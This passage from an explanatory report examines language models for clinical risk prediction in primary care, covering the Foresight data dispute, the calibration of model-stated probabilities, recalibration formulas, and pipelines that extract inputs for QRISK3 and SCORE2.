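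A related worry is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Experiments with fictional patients suggest that doctors already estimate percentages poorly, so the more important skills at risk are reading the notes and asking the right questions. A nurse who runs QRISK3 still has to take a blood pressure and ask about family history. A GP who receives a finished score drawn from the whole record can skip reading the notes and asking questions, and a trainee who starts this way may never learn to do either well. Supporters rely on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes, but clinicians who have stopped reading the notes will catch fewer of them.

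Practices could reduce this risk by having GPs record their own judgement before the score appears. Supporters can also argue that software that reads the notes leaves GPs more time to talk to the patient. The deskilling argument is plausible, but establishing it would require evidence that GPs who have used these scores do worse without them.

### The dispute over Foresight

Developers of an outcome-trained model need many patients' records, and in 2025 GPs' representatives objected to how one team had obtained them. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built Foresight to predict the next event in a patient's medical history. They trained it inside a secure system run by NHS England, using de-identified data from about 57 million people that covered more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The data included GP records that the health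 service had collected for Covid-19 research.

The joint IT committee of the RCGP and the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, had not known of this use. Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. The RCGP (2025) objected on grounds of trust and did not complain about the model's predictions. It argued that patients need to know that nobody is using their data beyond what they have allowed, and that without that trust any benefit from AI would suffer.

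NHS England paused the project on 29 May 2025. In its defence, it said that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data agreement, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). The British Heart Foundation, whose data science centre arranged the researchers' access, stressed that the data and the model stayed under NHS control and that members of the public had helped approve the research.

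*Medical Records*, a written answer to Parliament by Merron (2025), partly supports both sides. Independent advisers reviewed the overall agreement repeatedly between 2020 and 2022, but not the individual projects under it, including Foresight. An oversight committee within the research programme approved those projects, with one NHS representative among its members.

The project was still paused after the researchers published a preprint in August 2026, according to *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, a campaign group hostile to the project. The group says a complaint lost its basis when the Information Commissioner found that the data was controlled by NHS England and not by Health Data Research UK, the institute that houses the heart charity's centre. It also says the Commissioner found a failure to follow NHS England's rules. Outsiders cannot easily check either statement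 because the investigation report seems not to be public, as medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) notes. The group adds that the preprint contains no results, since the team had not asked to export any before the pause. Foresight therefore provides no evidence for or against the accuracy of such models.

The government has since directed NHS England to share the coded GP data from the pandemic for other health research, on certain conditions (NHS England, *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, 2026). The directions cover patients who have opted in, and Pulse reported that GPs cannot refuse to take part on those patients' behalf. This would not settle the argument about Foresight, because its developers wanted data on nearly everyone in England.

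GPs can still withhold some data. During a contract dispute unrelated to AI, the BMA (2026) urged practices to stop honouring voluntary agreements to share records for purposes other than care. A developer who relies on such agreements to fit or later recheck a model could lose access to the records.

medConfidential argues that very large models can embed patient data in a way no one can check. QRISK3's developers also used millions of patients' records, so the question of consent arose before language models. But QRISK3 is a short table of weights, from which nobody could recover a patient's history.

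A practice can use a general-purpose language model for direct estimates or extraction without training it on NHS records, but it must pass each patient's record to the model. The RCGP wants clarity about where suppliers keep such data, who controls it, how long they hold it and whether they reuse it. A contract can address those points, or the health service can run the model on its own computers. Neither arrangement would give a developer permission to train on the records of 57 million people.

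## Whether the probabilities a language model states are accurate

When a practice asks a general-purpose language model for a patient's risk, it gets a percentage that nobody has fitted to outcomes. Several groups have checked such percentages against what later happened to patients, mostly using hospital records. They found that language models often rank patients by risk fairly well, and that newer models tend to do it better. The percentages are less reliable. In one recent test, the average stated risk was about twelve times the true rate.

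### How a number comes out of a language model

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask for one and read the number in the answer. Software can also bypass the written number. It asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient will die in hospital, and reads the scores that the model gives to the possible next words. If the scores for "yes" and "no" are s₁ and s₂, the probability of "yes" is

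p = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

With scores of 1 and 3, p is about 12%. This figure measures how highly the model scores one word relative to another. It equals the patient's risk only if it happens to match how often such patients die.

Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, compared the two methods on 3,228 intensive care patients. When they asked gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, to write a number, seven values made up 75.3% of its estimates and one value made up 37.0%. For the smaller Qwen3-14B, seven values made up 86.5%. The answer-word probabilities for gpt-oss-120b were much finer, with 1,375 different values against 55 for the written numbers.

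The probabilities probably cluster because people tend to write round numbers. A model learns from text in which "10%" and "20%" are far more common than "13%", and that text rarely gives the true risk of an individual patient. A practice could not use the scores to rank patients who share a number, and if 37% of patients share one, moving the threshold past that value would add or remove more than a third of the list at once.

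Answer-word probabilities also have a weakness when the model reasons before it answers. When gpt-oss-120b did so in the same study, it gave its preferred answer a probability of at least 0.9998 for every patient. Most of its explanations (71.7%) ended in a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, which left little doubt about the next word. A clinician therefore cannot use this method to get both an explanation and a graded risk from an ordinary reasoning model.

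Another option is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. Jang and colleagues found that this beat a single written number only with about 30 or more answers per patient, at about 30 times the cost. Similarly, a model trained on medical histories can generate many possible futures for a patient. If 60 out of 100 include a readmission, the reported risk is 60%. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) warns that this figure is a frequency among simulations and still needs to be checked against real patients.

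### A test on Dutch general practice records

In *Prognostic Risk Prediction using Large Language Models*, Markus and Seinen ran the comparison closest to ordinary primary care. They used a database of Dutch GP records to predict dementia within five years in people aged 55 to 85, and heart failure or stroke within five years of a first diagnosis of type 2 diabetes.

Researchers recorded each patient's age, sex and 47 yes-or-no items from the previous year, such as asthma, smoking or a prescription for steroids. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, to three quarters of the patients. For the remaining quarter, they gave a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same items as a text list, with no outcome data to learn from, and asked for a probability and a one-sentence reason.

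| | Dementia | Heart failure or stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 30,985 | 9,109 |
| Had the outcome | 2.29% | 6.81% |
| AUROC, language model | 0.742 | 0.684 |
| AUROC, logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.779 |

The regression ranked patients clearly better in both tasks. The test quarters contained about 180 cases of dementia and 155 of heart failure or stroke, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The regression's percentages were also much closer to the observed risks.

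The language model again repeated a few values. The prompt may have made this worse by asking for two decimal places, a coarse scale for an outcome that only 2.29% of patients have. A patient with a risk of 1.6% and another with 2.4% would both get 0.02.

This is good evidence that a practice with coded data should prefer a fitted formula, where one exists, to a small language model. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because Markus and Seinen chose theirs partly for its speed and small size and gave it no free text, where a language model is most useful. It also had no measurements, such as blood pressure or cholesterol, though neither did the regression.

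### Newer models, mostly on hospital records

Early results with hospital data were worse. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 ranked patients little better than chance and GPT-4 only somewhat better. Both did far worse than models fitted to local outcomes.

Later studies tested stronger models. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 15 large language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with 16 older or specialised ones. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models in Intensive Care Unit Mortality* (2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 435 patients with a brain haemorrhage. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-5.1. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) built a model from Qwen3.5-9B to return answer-word probabilities without writing any text. The table gives the AUROC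 of each language model beside that of a model fitted to outcomes for the same task.

| Source | Task | Language model | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Hospital outcomes, public American data | GPT-4: 0.602 | 0.894 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Death in hospital, from admission notes | DeepSeek-R1: 0.908; GPT-5: 0.898 | 0.880 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Death in hospital, from coded data | GPT-5: 0.813 | 0.943 |
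| Jang and colleagues | Death in hospital, from intensive care measurements | GPT-5.1: 0.839 | 0.878 |
| Jang and colleagues | Sepsis within six hours | GPT-5.1: 0.722 | 0.897 |
| *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models in Intensive Care Unit Mortality* | Death after brain haemorrhage, from 18 coded items | GPT-5.3 Instant: 0.861 to 0.874 | 0.913 |
| Lee and colleagues | Death in hospital, from the record at 24 hours | MedJev: 0.926 | 0.902 |

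Language models perform best on clinical notes. On coded data and measurements, a model fitted to a large number of recorded outcomes usually still performs better. This supports the argument that language models are useful mainly for information found only in the text.

The lead on notes is less certain than it looks, because the test set had only 200 patients, 20 of whom died. Moving one of those deaths from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUROC by 0.05, which is more than the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and the fitted model. Zhu and colleagues report a much higher AUROC, 0.979, for DeepSeek-V3.1, but that model read discharge summaries, which doctors write after the patient has died or gone home. The researchers removed explicit words such as "deceased", but the rest of a summary can still reveal the outcome, so they describe the task as classifying documents.

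MedJev's result also calls for some caution, because Lee and colleagues fitted the rival model to at most 1,000 hospital admissions, although more than 265,000 were available, and the difference between the two models could have been due to chance. They had also adapted MedJev using notes from the same hospital database, which may have helped it. For predicting admission from the emergency department, where local habits matter more, the fitted model did clearly better, scoring 0.809 against MedJev's 0.745.

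A language model can be the better choice when outcome data are scarce. Zhu and colleagues fitted conventional models to only ten examples, and the best scored 0.800 for predicting death in hospital. GPT-4o scored 0.860 with a carefully designed prompt that included worked examples. This could matter for a rare or new disease, but it matters little for heart attacks, because QRISK3 already draws on millions of records.

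More data in the prompt did not always help. For readmission within 30 days, GPT-5 scored 0.863 from the discharge summary, 0.657 from coded data and 0.738 from both together. A practice that pasted whole records into the prompt could therefore rank its patients' risk less accurately than if it used the discharge summaries alone.

None of these hospital results carries over directly to general practice. Whether a patient in intensive care will die within days depends heavily on signs already in the record, such as coma or failing kidneys, while a healthy 55-year-old's ten-year risk of heart disease depends on small differences between broadly similar people. Newer models have also replaced most of those in the table. If the improvement since GPT-4 has continued, the gap on coded data may be smaller now.

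### Good rankings with wrong percentages

Most of these comparisons measure how well models rank patients by risk, and the models' calibration is often much worse than their ranking. MedJev ranked patients by their risk of death about as well as any model in the table, but the average risk it stated was 31.2%, and only 2.6% of the patients died.

Expected calibration error, a common summary of such errors, is the average gap between stated and observed risk across groups of patients with similar stated risks. MedJev's error was 0.286, or nearly 29 percentage points, for death in hospital. In the study by Jang and colleagues, GPT-5.1's error was 0.161 for sepsis, which only 4% of patients developed.

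Exam results don't show whether the probabilities a model states for patients are accurate. On multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, MedJev's confidence matched its accuracy closely, with errors of 0.028 and 0.039. But one of the four or five options on an exam question is always right, whereas a bad outcome may be rare among patients, and a model without local figures can't reliably estimate how rare.

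Sorting patients' requests by urgency raises the same problem. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave five models partial case histories and asked for the probability that each of four actions was right: ask for more information, self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. GPT Sol chose the reference action most often. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, ranked fourth on that measure but had the smallest error in its probabilities. Its error score was 0.610, against 0.632 for GPT Sol and 0.750 for giving every action 25%. These differences are small, and the test had only 135 decision points from 62 cases, but a practice cannot assume that the model that makes the best decisions also gives the most accurate probabilities.

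The models also often recommended an action when the patient's history contained too little information to support one. Of the 37 points where the right step was to ask for more information, GPT Sol identified 10 and the other models identified between none and four. The researchers had turned reasoning off or set it to a minimum, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

Even without outcome data, researchers can check whether a model's risk estimates respond sensibly when a risk factor changes. *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models* did this for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure in pregnancy, using 129 invented scenarios and a validated formula. Eight models' scores for agreement with the formula ranged from 0.59 to 0.81. Low agreement would suggest a problem with the estimates, but, as the study notes, high agreement does not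 show that they are accurate.

### Fitting a model to outcomes

A language model can also help estimate a patient's risk without stating a probability itself. It can turn the patient's record into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar records. A conventional formula, fitted to patients with known outcomes, then converts the embedding into a probability. The combination is an outcome-trained model, which learns from the data how common the outcome is.

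Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, tested a language model on 15 prediction tasks using Stanford records. They replaced each medical code with its description in words, passed the text through Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and fed the result to a logistic regression. The average AUROC was 0.769, the same as for a specialised model trained on 2.57 million Stanford records. A standard machine-learning model fitted to counts of the codes scored 0.777.

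The embeddings did better on data from another country. Among 387,464 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research cohort, they scored 0.751, against 0.736 for the specialised model and 0.708 for the counts. The specialised model recognised only 16% of the British codes, while the language model could process the descriptions of all of them. So the main advantage of embeddings is that they still work well when the record system changes. However, the language model took almost 22 hours to process the Stanford data, compared with six minutes for the specialised model.

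A language model fitted to patient outcomes can still state inaccurate probabilities. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, found that some small medical language models they had fitted to hospital notes made confident but wrong predictions about high-risk patients. They added a penalty for confident mistakes and pulled each estimate towards the rate of events among patients with similar notes. For death within seven days, these changes cut the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, from 0.032 to 0.015. The ranking of patients by risk also improved slightly.

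The largest test on primary care records was of SurvivEHR, the transformer trained on coded events from UK practices. Gadd and colleagues used it to predict five-year risks in a cohort of 572,096 people with type 2 diabetes. They compared it with a Cox model, the type of regression behind QRISK3.

| C statistic | High blood pressure | Cardiovascular disease |
|---|---|---|
| SurvivEHR, without fitting to the outcome | 0.561 | 0.555 |
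| Cox model | 0.769 | 0.665 |
| SurvivEHR, fitted to the outcome | 0.824 | 0.691 |

After fitting, SurvivEHR's predictions agreed well with the observed risks at every interval from six months to five years. Its gain over the Cox model is substantial for high blood pressure but small for cardiovascular disease. Some of the cardiovascular gain may come from the data rather than the method, because SurvivEHR used each patient's whole history and the Cox model used only the latest values. When the researchers fitted and tested both models only on patients in the North East of England, the Cox model did better for cardiovascular disease, scoring 0.666 to SurvivEHR's 0.637.

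As the top row of the table shows, SurvivEHR ranked patients barely better than chance until the researchers fitted it to the question, despite its vast training data. They had originally trained it to predict the next event in a record, often a prescription or a blood test, rather than what would happen over five years. When it forecast several events in a row, its predictions after four steps were no better than a list of the most common events.

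*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* reports that a one-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on five hospital tasks beat general-purpose models many times its size and gave well-calibrated probabilities on all five.

### Correcting the percentages

If a model ranks patients well but states the wrong percentages, a short formula can often correct them. The method is called recalibration. It uses the log-odds, or logit, of a probability:

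logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The corrected probability p′ then comes from

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

The intercept a raises or lowers every risk. The slope b spreads the risks out if it is above 1 and pulls them together if it is below 1. Developers estimate both from patients whose outcomes they know.

In *DIASENTINEL*, Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted Qwen2.5-14B to predict which patients would develop type 2 diabetes within a year, for use at a hospital in Taiwan. Among 4,982 patients, the model's average prediction was 21.3%, but only 6.0% developed diabetes. These two averages alone are enough to calculate a rough correction. The logit of 0.213 is −1.31 and the logit of 0.060 is −2.75, so with a slope of 1, the intercept is about −1.44.

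A stated risk of 40% has a logit of −0.41. Adding the correction of −1.44 gives −1.85, or a risk of about 14%. The correction multiplies every patient's odds by 0.24.

This shortcut treats all patients as if they were average. Shueh and colleagues instead fitted the formula to individual patients and got an intercept of −1.5693 and a slope of 1.0049, which lowers the risks a little further.

| Stated risk | Rough correction | Fitted correction |
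|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| 40% | 14% | 12% |
| 70% | 36% | 33% |

Without the correction, a patient with about a one in twenty chance of diabetes would hear that it was one in five. The corrected predictions were close to the observed rates. Among patients the system labels high risk, the average prediction was 11.5%, and 11.7% developed diabetes. In the low-risk group, the figures were 2.4% and 2.2%. The calibration slope was almost exactly 1, so nearly all of the error had been in the overall level of the predictions.

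Recalibration needs far less data than fitting a new model. In the test by Lee and colleagues, 50 patients with known outcomes were enough to cut MedJev's calibration error for death in hospital from 0.286 to about 0.03, averaged over ten random samples. But at a death rate of 2.6%, a sample of 50 typically contains one or two deaths, and a hospital whose sample had none would get a very different correction.

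Recalibration is harder in general practice because some outcomes take years to appear. To recalibrate a ten-year cardiovascular risk, a practice would have to wait ten years for the outcomes or run the model on records as they stood ten years ago, which would reflect the treatments and recording habits of that time. Waiting is practical for emergency admissions within a year.

### What recalibration cannot fix

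Recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk, and patients who had the same stated risk before it still do afterwards. Even if Markus and Seinen had corrected their language model's percentages perfectly, its AUROC for dementia would still have been 0.742.

Good calibration alone is of little use. The triage test by You and colleagues included a baseline that ignored the patient and always gave the four actions their usual frequencies as probabilities. Its calibration error was 0.009, lower than that of all five models, but it was useless for deciding what any particular patient needed.

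A correction may also not hold for populations other than the one whose outcomes were used to fit it. Suppose another clinic used the corrected diabetes system on patients with the same input data, but only 2% of them developed diabetes. The average prediction would be three times too high. Applying a correction to a different task is also risky. When Lee and colleagues applied a setting fitted on exam questions to diagnoses from published case reports, the calibration error rose from 0.071 to 0.112. A correction fitted to all patients together can also leave errors in particular groups.

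Changing the prompt can undo a correction even when the model and the patients stay the same. In the brain haemorrhage study, the researchers tried four prompts with GPT-5.3 Instant. The AUROC hardly changed, but the stated risks did. At a threshold of 50%, the model flagged about 115 of the 349 patients who survived with one prompt and about 216 with another. The prompt that produced the most flags included examples of earlier patients, all of whom had died. The threshold that best separated deaths from survivors ranged from 74% to 88% depending on the prompt, compared with 16% for the fitted model.

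Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. You et al. asked Jev whether each case history contained enough information, then asked again in different words. The rewording changed 15 or 17 of 135 answers, depending on the format of the question, while repeating the identical request changed only one or two.

The model may also change without the practice knowing. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models in Intensive Care Unit Mortality* could not give the exact version it tested, because the ChatGPT website did not show one. Jang and colleagues wanted to extend an earlier method that relied on ChatGPT, but the version it used was no longer available, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol instead. If a supplier replaced its model, the practice would need to check the calibration again, but it might not learn of the change until the number of flagged patients jumped.

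A practice can avoid this by running a downloadable model that nobody else can alter. MedJev, for instance, runs on a laptop and takes about two seconds per hospital record. Even a model that stays the same can become less accurate, because patients, treatments and recording habits change. This gradual loss of accuracy, called drift, also affects QRISK3.

### When the model puts the risk into words

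A language model can state a correct probability but describe it badly in words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) asked nine models to turn predictions into phrases. They simulated 100 predictions with different levels of risk and uncertainty. They gave each model a set of probabilities from one prediction and had it choose from seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and seven more for how certain the prediction was. The settings included cancer, drug allergy, floods and gambling.

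A model lost marks for using phrases in the wrong order, such as calling a 35% risk "likely" and a 45% risk "unlikely", and for leaving some phrases unused. The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input again, but the order of the phrases often did not match the order of the numbers. They did worse at describing uncertainty than at describing likelihood. The setting also affected which phrase they chose, so they could describe the same probability differently for cancer than for a flood.

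The researchers then supplied the correct summary figures, so the models only had to choose the words. The setting then mattered less, but the words still matched the numbers poorly. Most of the nine models were small, though GPT-5.4 was among them, and the study did not test how patients understood the phrases. Practices still have good reason not to let a language model describe a risk in its own words. The software can instead attach fixed wording to each range of risk, or show the number as people out of 100, as NICE's statin leaflet does.

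The reasons a model gives for a risk can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues had clinicians review the explanations for 60 predictions of bad outcomes that did not happen. In 28.3% of the explanations, at least one reviewer found a factual error, such as a disease the patient did not have. A GP who checks the patient's record can catch such an error.

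## Using the language model to read the record and a fixed formula to compute the risk

An extraction pipeline, in which the language model only finds the inputs for a fixed formula, is the main compromise between the two cases. It makes use of free text, as supporters want, while relying on a formula that researchers have already tested on patients, which addresses critics' concerns. The language model can still get facts wrong, such as whether a patient smokes, but a GP can check these far more easily than a percentage.

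### How the pipeline works

A pipeline's developers first have to define each input exactly as the formula does. QRISK3 counts a family history only if a parent or sibling had coronary heart disease before the age of 60, so "father had a bad heart" is not enough. Without these definitions, a language model tends to use the everyday meaning of a term. In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) describe this problem with HAS-BLED, a bleeding-risk score. It adds a point for high blood pressure only if the systolic pressure is above 160, but models often added it for patients whose blood pressure was well controlled.

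The language model then extracts each input along with the passage it came from. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, had a model label every input as present, absent or unknown and copy the shortest passage that supported its answer. Ordinary code then searched the note for those exact words and changed the input to unknown if it didn't find them. This check catches invented facts but misses real passages that the model has misread.

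Next, software checks the values. The system in *MedCalc-Pro* by Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026) checks that no input is missing and that each value has the right type, an allowed category and the correct units. It then rechecks the values against the clinical text and repeats the extraction if any check fails. The unit check matters for cholesterol, because 5 mmol/L is about 193 mg/dL.

Ordinary code then computes the score. The code should also decide whether the formula applies to the patient, since language models can get this wrong. In the SCORE2 study by Ferreira Santos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly withheld the formula in 55% of the cases where it applied.

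Finally, the clinician sees the score and the inputs together, with the source passages. Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, connected GPT-4 to QRISK3 and showed the user which tool the model had used and with what inputs. The user could also change one input, such as smoking, and get a new score. The system answered 126 of 127 questions correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4 alone. But many of the questions were about how QRISK3 was developed or what NICE recommends, and the patient's data was supplied ready to use, so the study did not test whether the model could read records.

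### The SCORE2 study on fictional notes

Ferreira Santos and colleagues scored their eleven models separately on reading the 30 notes and on classifying the patients. For reading, they used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported facts that are correct with the share of facts in the notes that the model found, and has a maximum of 1. All eleven models scored between 0.97 and 0.99 for the traditional risk factors. Smoking status had the lowest score of the SCORE2 inputs, at 0.94.

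The study measured agreement on the final risk category with weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalises an error of two categories more than an error of one. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.69 against the panel of cardiologists. Eight doctors who classified the same notes on their own had a pooled score of 0.52, with individual scores from 0.15 to 0.93. Ten of the eleven models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it, which could leave high-risk patients without an offer of treatment.

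The models' answers were also inconsistent. The stated percentage matched the stated category in 38% to 86% of answers, depending on the model. When the researchers put the extracted values into a spreadsheet instead, agreement with the cardiologists rose for every model. The table shows results for four of the models on the 20 notes where SCORE2 applied.

| Model | Kappa, model's own category | Kappa, category from the formula |
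|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Grok-3 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.87 |

With the formula, all eleven models scored between 0.85 and 0.90. GPT-5 Nano was the worst at classifying patients but read the notes almost as well as the others, so a practice may not need the most capable model for this job.

These figures probably make the pipeline look better than it is. The doctors' 0.52 covers all 30 notes, including the ten where SCORE2 did not apply, so it is not directly comparable with 0.85 to 0.90. The cardiologists on the panel followed a guideline that uses SCORE2, so a spreadsheet containing SCORE2 was bound to agree with them if it had the right inputs. The study is good evidence that language models can read short, tidy notes, but it cannot show whether the scores predict heart attacks, because the patients were fictional.

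### The Berlin study on real hospital documents

Roeschl and colleagues used real documents from a heart centre in Berlin, covering 179 patients treated for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and 76 with severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced three scores: HAS-BLED, CHA₂DS₂-VASc for stroke risk, and EuroSCORE II for the risk of death after heart surgery. Two cardiologists worked out the correct scores from the same documents, and a third settled disagreements.

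The researchers measured agreement on risk categories with Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Source of the score | Mean agreement with the cardiologists |
|---|---|
| Pipelines with expert definitions | 0.78 |
| Models with retrieved literature, and code for the arithmetic | 0.39 |
| Models alone | 0.32 |
| Treating doctors | 0.31 |

The models with retrieved literature looked up the definition of each input in published papers, then passed their answers to code that computed the score. They did little better than the models alone. The full pipeline used the same kind of code but had instructions written by experts. One instruction was to infer diabetes from the latest HbA1c, a blood sugar test, even if no letter mentioned the diagnosis. So on average, most of the improvement came from careful definitions, which take clinicians' time to write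 and may partly reflect how one hospital writes its letters.

Arithmetic errors were more common with the more complicated score. CHA₂DS₂-VASc is a sum of points, and each model's total matched its own components more than 97% of the time. EuroSCORE II, like QRISK3 and SCORE2, is a regression formula. For five of the six models, the EuroSCORE II result matched the components in at most 15.8% of cases.

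The study compared the pipeline with scores that doctors had recorded in routine paperwork, and some doctors may have copied an old score forward. Doctors who sat down to calculate the scores would probably have done better. Only 20.1% of the patients with atrial fibrillation had a HAS-BLED score on record.

The errors could still affect treatment. Among 142 patients whose doctors had recorded a stroke score, a pipeline using DeepSeek-R1 correctly found 11 who needed a recommendation for anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots) but whose recorded scores were too low to trigger one. It also found two who might not have needed the drugs. Both the pipeline and the doctors missed two other patients who needed them.

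### Why GP records may be harder

For each patient with atrial fibrillation, the models in Berlin read a single discharge letter, which is a summary that one doctor writes for another. For each valve patient, they read two letters and three test reports, and the study left out patients whose documents were incomplete. The researchers also corrected scanning errors that affected important facts.

A GP record may cover decades in short entries by dozens of people, and no one has summarised it. It may list a patient as a smoker in 2009, an ex-smoker in 2016 and a smoker again in a hospital letter that copied an old history. A pipeline needs rules for which entry to believe and for what to do when free text contradicts a coded entry. It must also find several blood pressure readings, not just the latest, because the full version of QRISK3 uses the variation between them.

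False findings also matter more where a disease is rare. Suppose a model finds every real case of a disease but also reports it in 1% of the people who do not have it. In a hospital group of 100 patients, 50 of whom have the disease, it would report one false case at most. In a practice of 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, it would report 98 false cases, so about a third of the patients it listed would not have the disease.

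Family history of early cardiovascular disease could be a particular problem, because QRISK3 needs it and it is often recorded in a letter. In the SCORE2 study, the models' F1 score for this item was only 0.32, although that estimate is rough because only one of the 30 notes contained such a history.

Practices can limit the harm from misread records by taking blood pressure, cholesterol and diagnoses from coded fields and using the language model only to fill gaps. Hospital results, such as those from Berlin, are encouraging for this narrower task, but they do not show how often the model would misread an old or contradictory GP record.

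### From a misread sentence to a statin

Suppose a nurse writes that a woman "smoked 15 a day until 2016". QRISK3 should treat her as a former smoker, and her true score is 7%. But the language model extracts "current smoker, 15 a day" and cites "smoked 15 a day" as the source. Those words are in the note, so the software accepts the extraction.

If QRISK3's hazard ratios for women of average age hold for her, the mistake changes her ratio for smoking from 1.14 to 1.95, which multiplies her hazard by about 1.71. Her new score is

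1 − (1 − 0.07)^1.71 = 0.117

The pipeline therefore reports about 12% instead of 7%. This is above NICE's 10% threshold, so a GP would be expected to offer her atorvastatin. The formula's calculation is correct, and the number looks plausible.

The GP could catch this error by asking whether she still smokes. Showing the whole sentence and its date on the screen would also help, since the shortest matching passage leaves out "until 2016".

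A mistake that lowers the score is harder to catch. If the model read the 55-year-old smoker as a former smoker, her score would fall from 11% to about 7%, and nobody would open her record and notice the error. To find such cases, a practice would need to check a sample of the patients the pipeline had not flagged.

Many extraction errors do not change treatment. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man with chest pain who took atorvastatin. The paper's model did not infer that he had high cholesterol. His HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem, therefore came out as 4 instead of 5, but both scores mean moderate risk.

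But even when a model extracts each input with high accuracy, the final score can often be wrong, because small error rates add up when a formula has many inputs. In the same study, the model extracted 97.5% of individual inputs correctly, and the formulas needed about six inputs each. If errors were independent, all six would be right for about 86% of patients. For a formula with twenty inputs, like QRISK3, the figure would be about 60%. These estimates are too low for a practice that takes most inputs from codes. Errors in real notes also tend to cluster in the same patients, which raises the share of patients with no errors.

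### When the record does not contain the answer

A patient whose note doesn't mention a family history may still have one. Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, used 1,200 invented emergency cases and six formulas to test what happens when software treats missing facts as normal. The software put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. When it instead kept missing facts as unknown and asked a simulated clinician for the ones that mattered, the share fell to 0.1%.

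The software decided what to ask by computing the lowest and highest possible scores. If both fell in the same category, it asked nothing. For the 55-year-old woman, an unknown family history gives a range of about 7% to 11%, which includes the 10% threshold, so someone should ask her about it. For a woman whose range is 3% to 5%, the answer would not change the advice. In the invented cases, this method was as accurate as asking about every missing fact and needed about half as many questions.

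This approach would be harder to use with QRISK3. If the software treated every illness that the record does not mention as unknown, the range would cross 10% for many middle-aged patients. A GP record with no mention of atrial fibrillation is reasonable evidence that the patient has never been diagnosed with it. A record with no mention of a mother's heart attack is much weaker evidence that she never had one. Developers would have to decide, for each input, whether to treat a missing entry as absent or unknown.

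Real documents often omit information the formula needs. Among 584 published case reports, Vera Zúñiga found that only 52% contained enough information to determine the patient's risk category, and for the HEART score only 13% did. Even the cardiologists in Berlin were told to assume that missing laboratory values were normal, so a pipeline could match their scores and still be wrong about a patient's risk.

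### Limits of the formula itself

A pipeline's risk score can reflect only the facts that its formula takes as inputs. In the SCORE2 study, more than half of the notes contained something that can modify a patient's risk but is not a SCORE2 input, such as sleep apnoea or calcium in the coronary arteries. Software could list these facts beside the score, but the GP would have to judge how much they matter. The models were also worse at finding them, with F1 scores between 0.58 and 0.82.

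A pipeline also cannot compute risk for outcomes that have no formula, so it lacks much of the flexibility that some supporters value in language models.

Perfect extraction also cannot correct a formula that is badly calibrated for the local population. The PCE would still overestimate risk in Chinese men, and a supplier that installed the wrong regional version of SCORE2 would give every patient a wrong score. These errors are at least consistent, so researchers with local outcome data can measure them and recalibrate the formula once for everyone.

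Formulas also go out of date, and programmers make mistakes when coding them. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, reviewed the 55 formulas in MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of medical calculation. They had concerns about the version, use or coefficients of 16, and current guidelines have replaced four of those. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 errors in the test's code. Because of one misspelt word, a score for long-term illness never gave points for liver disease.

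### Whether a model with a calculator is enough

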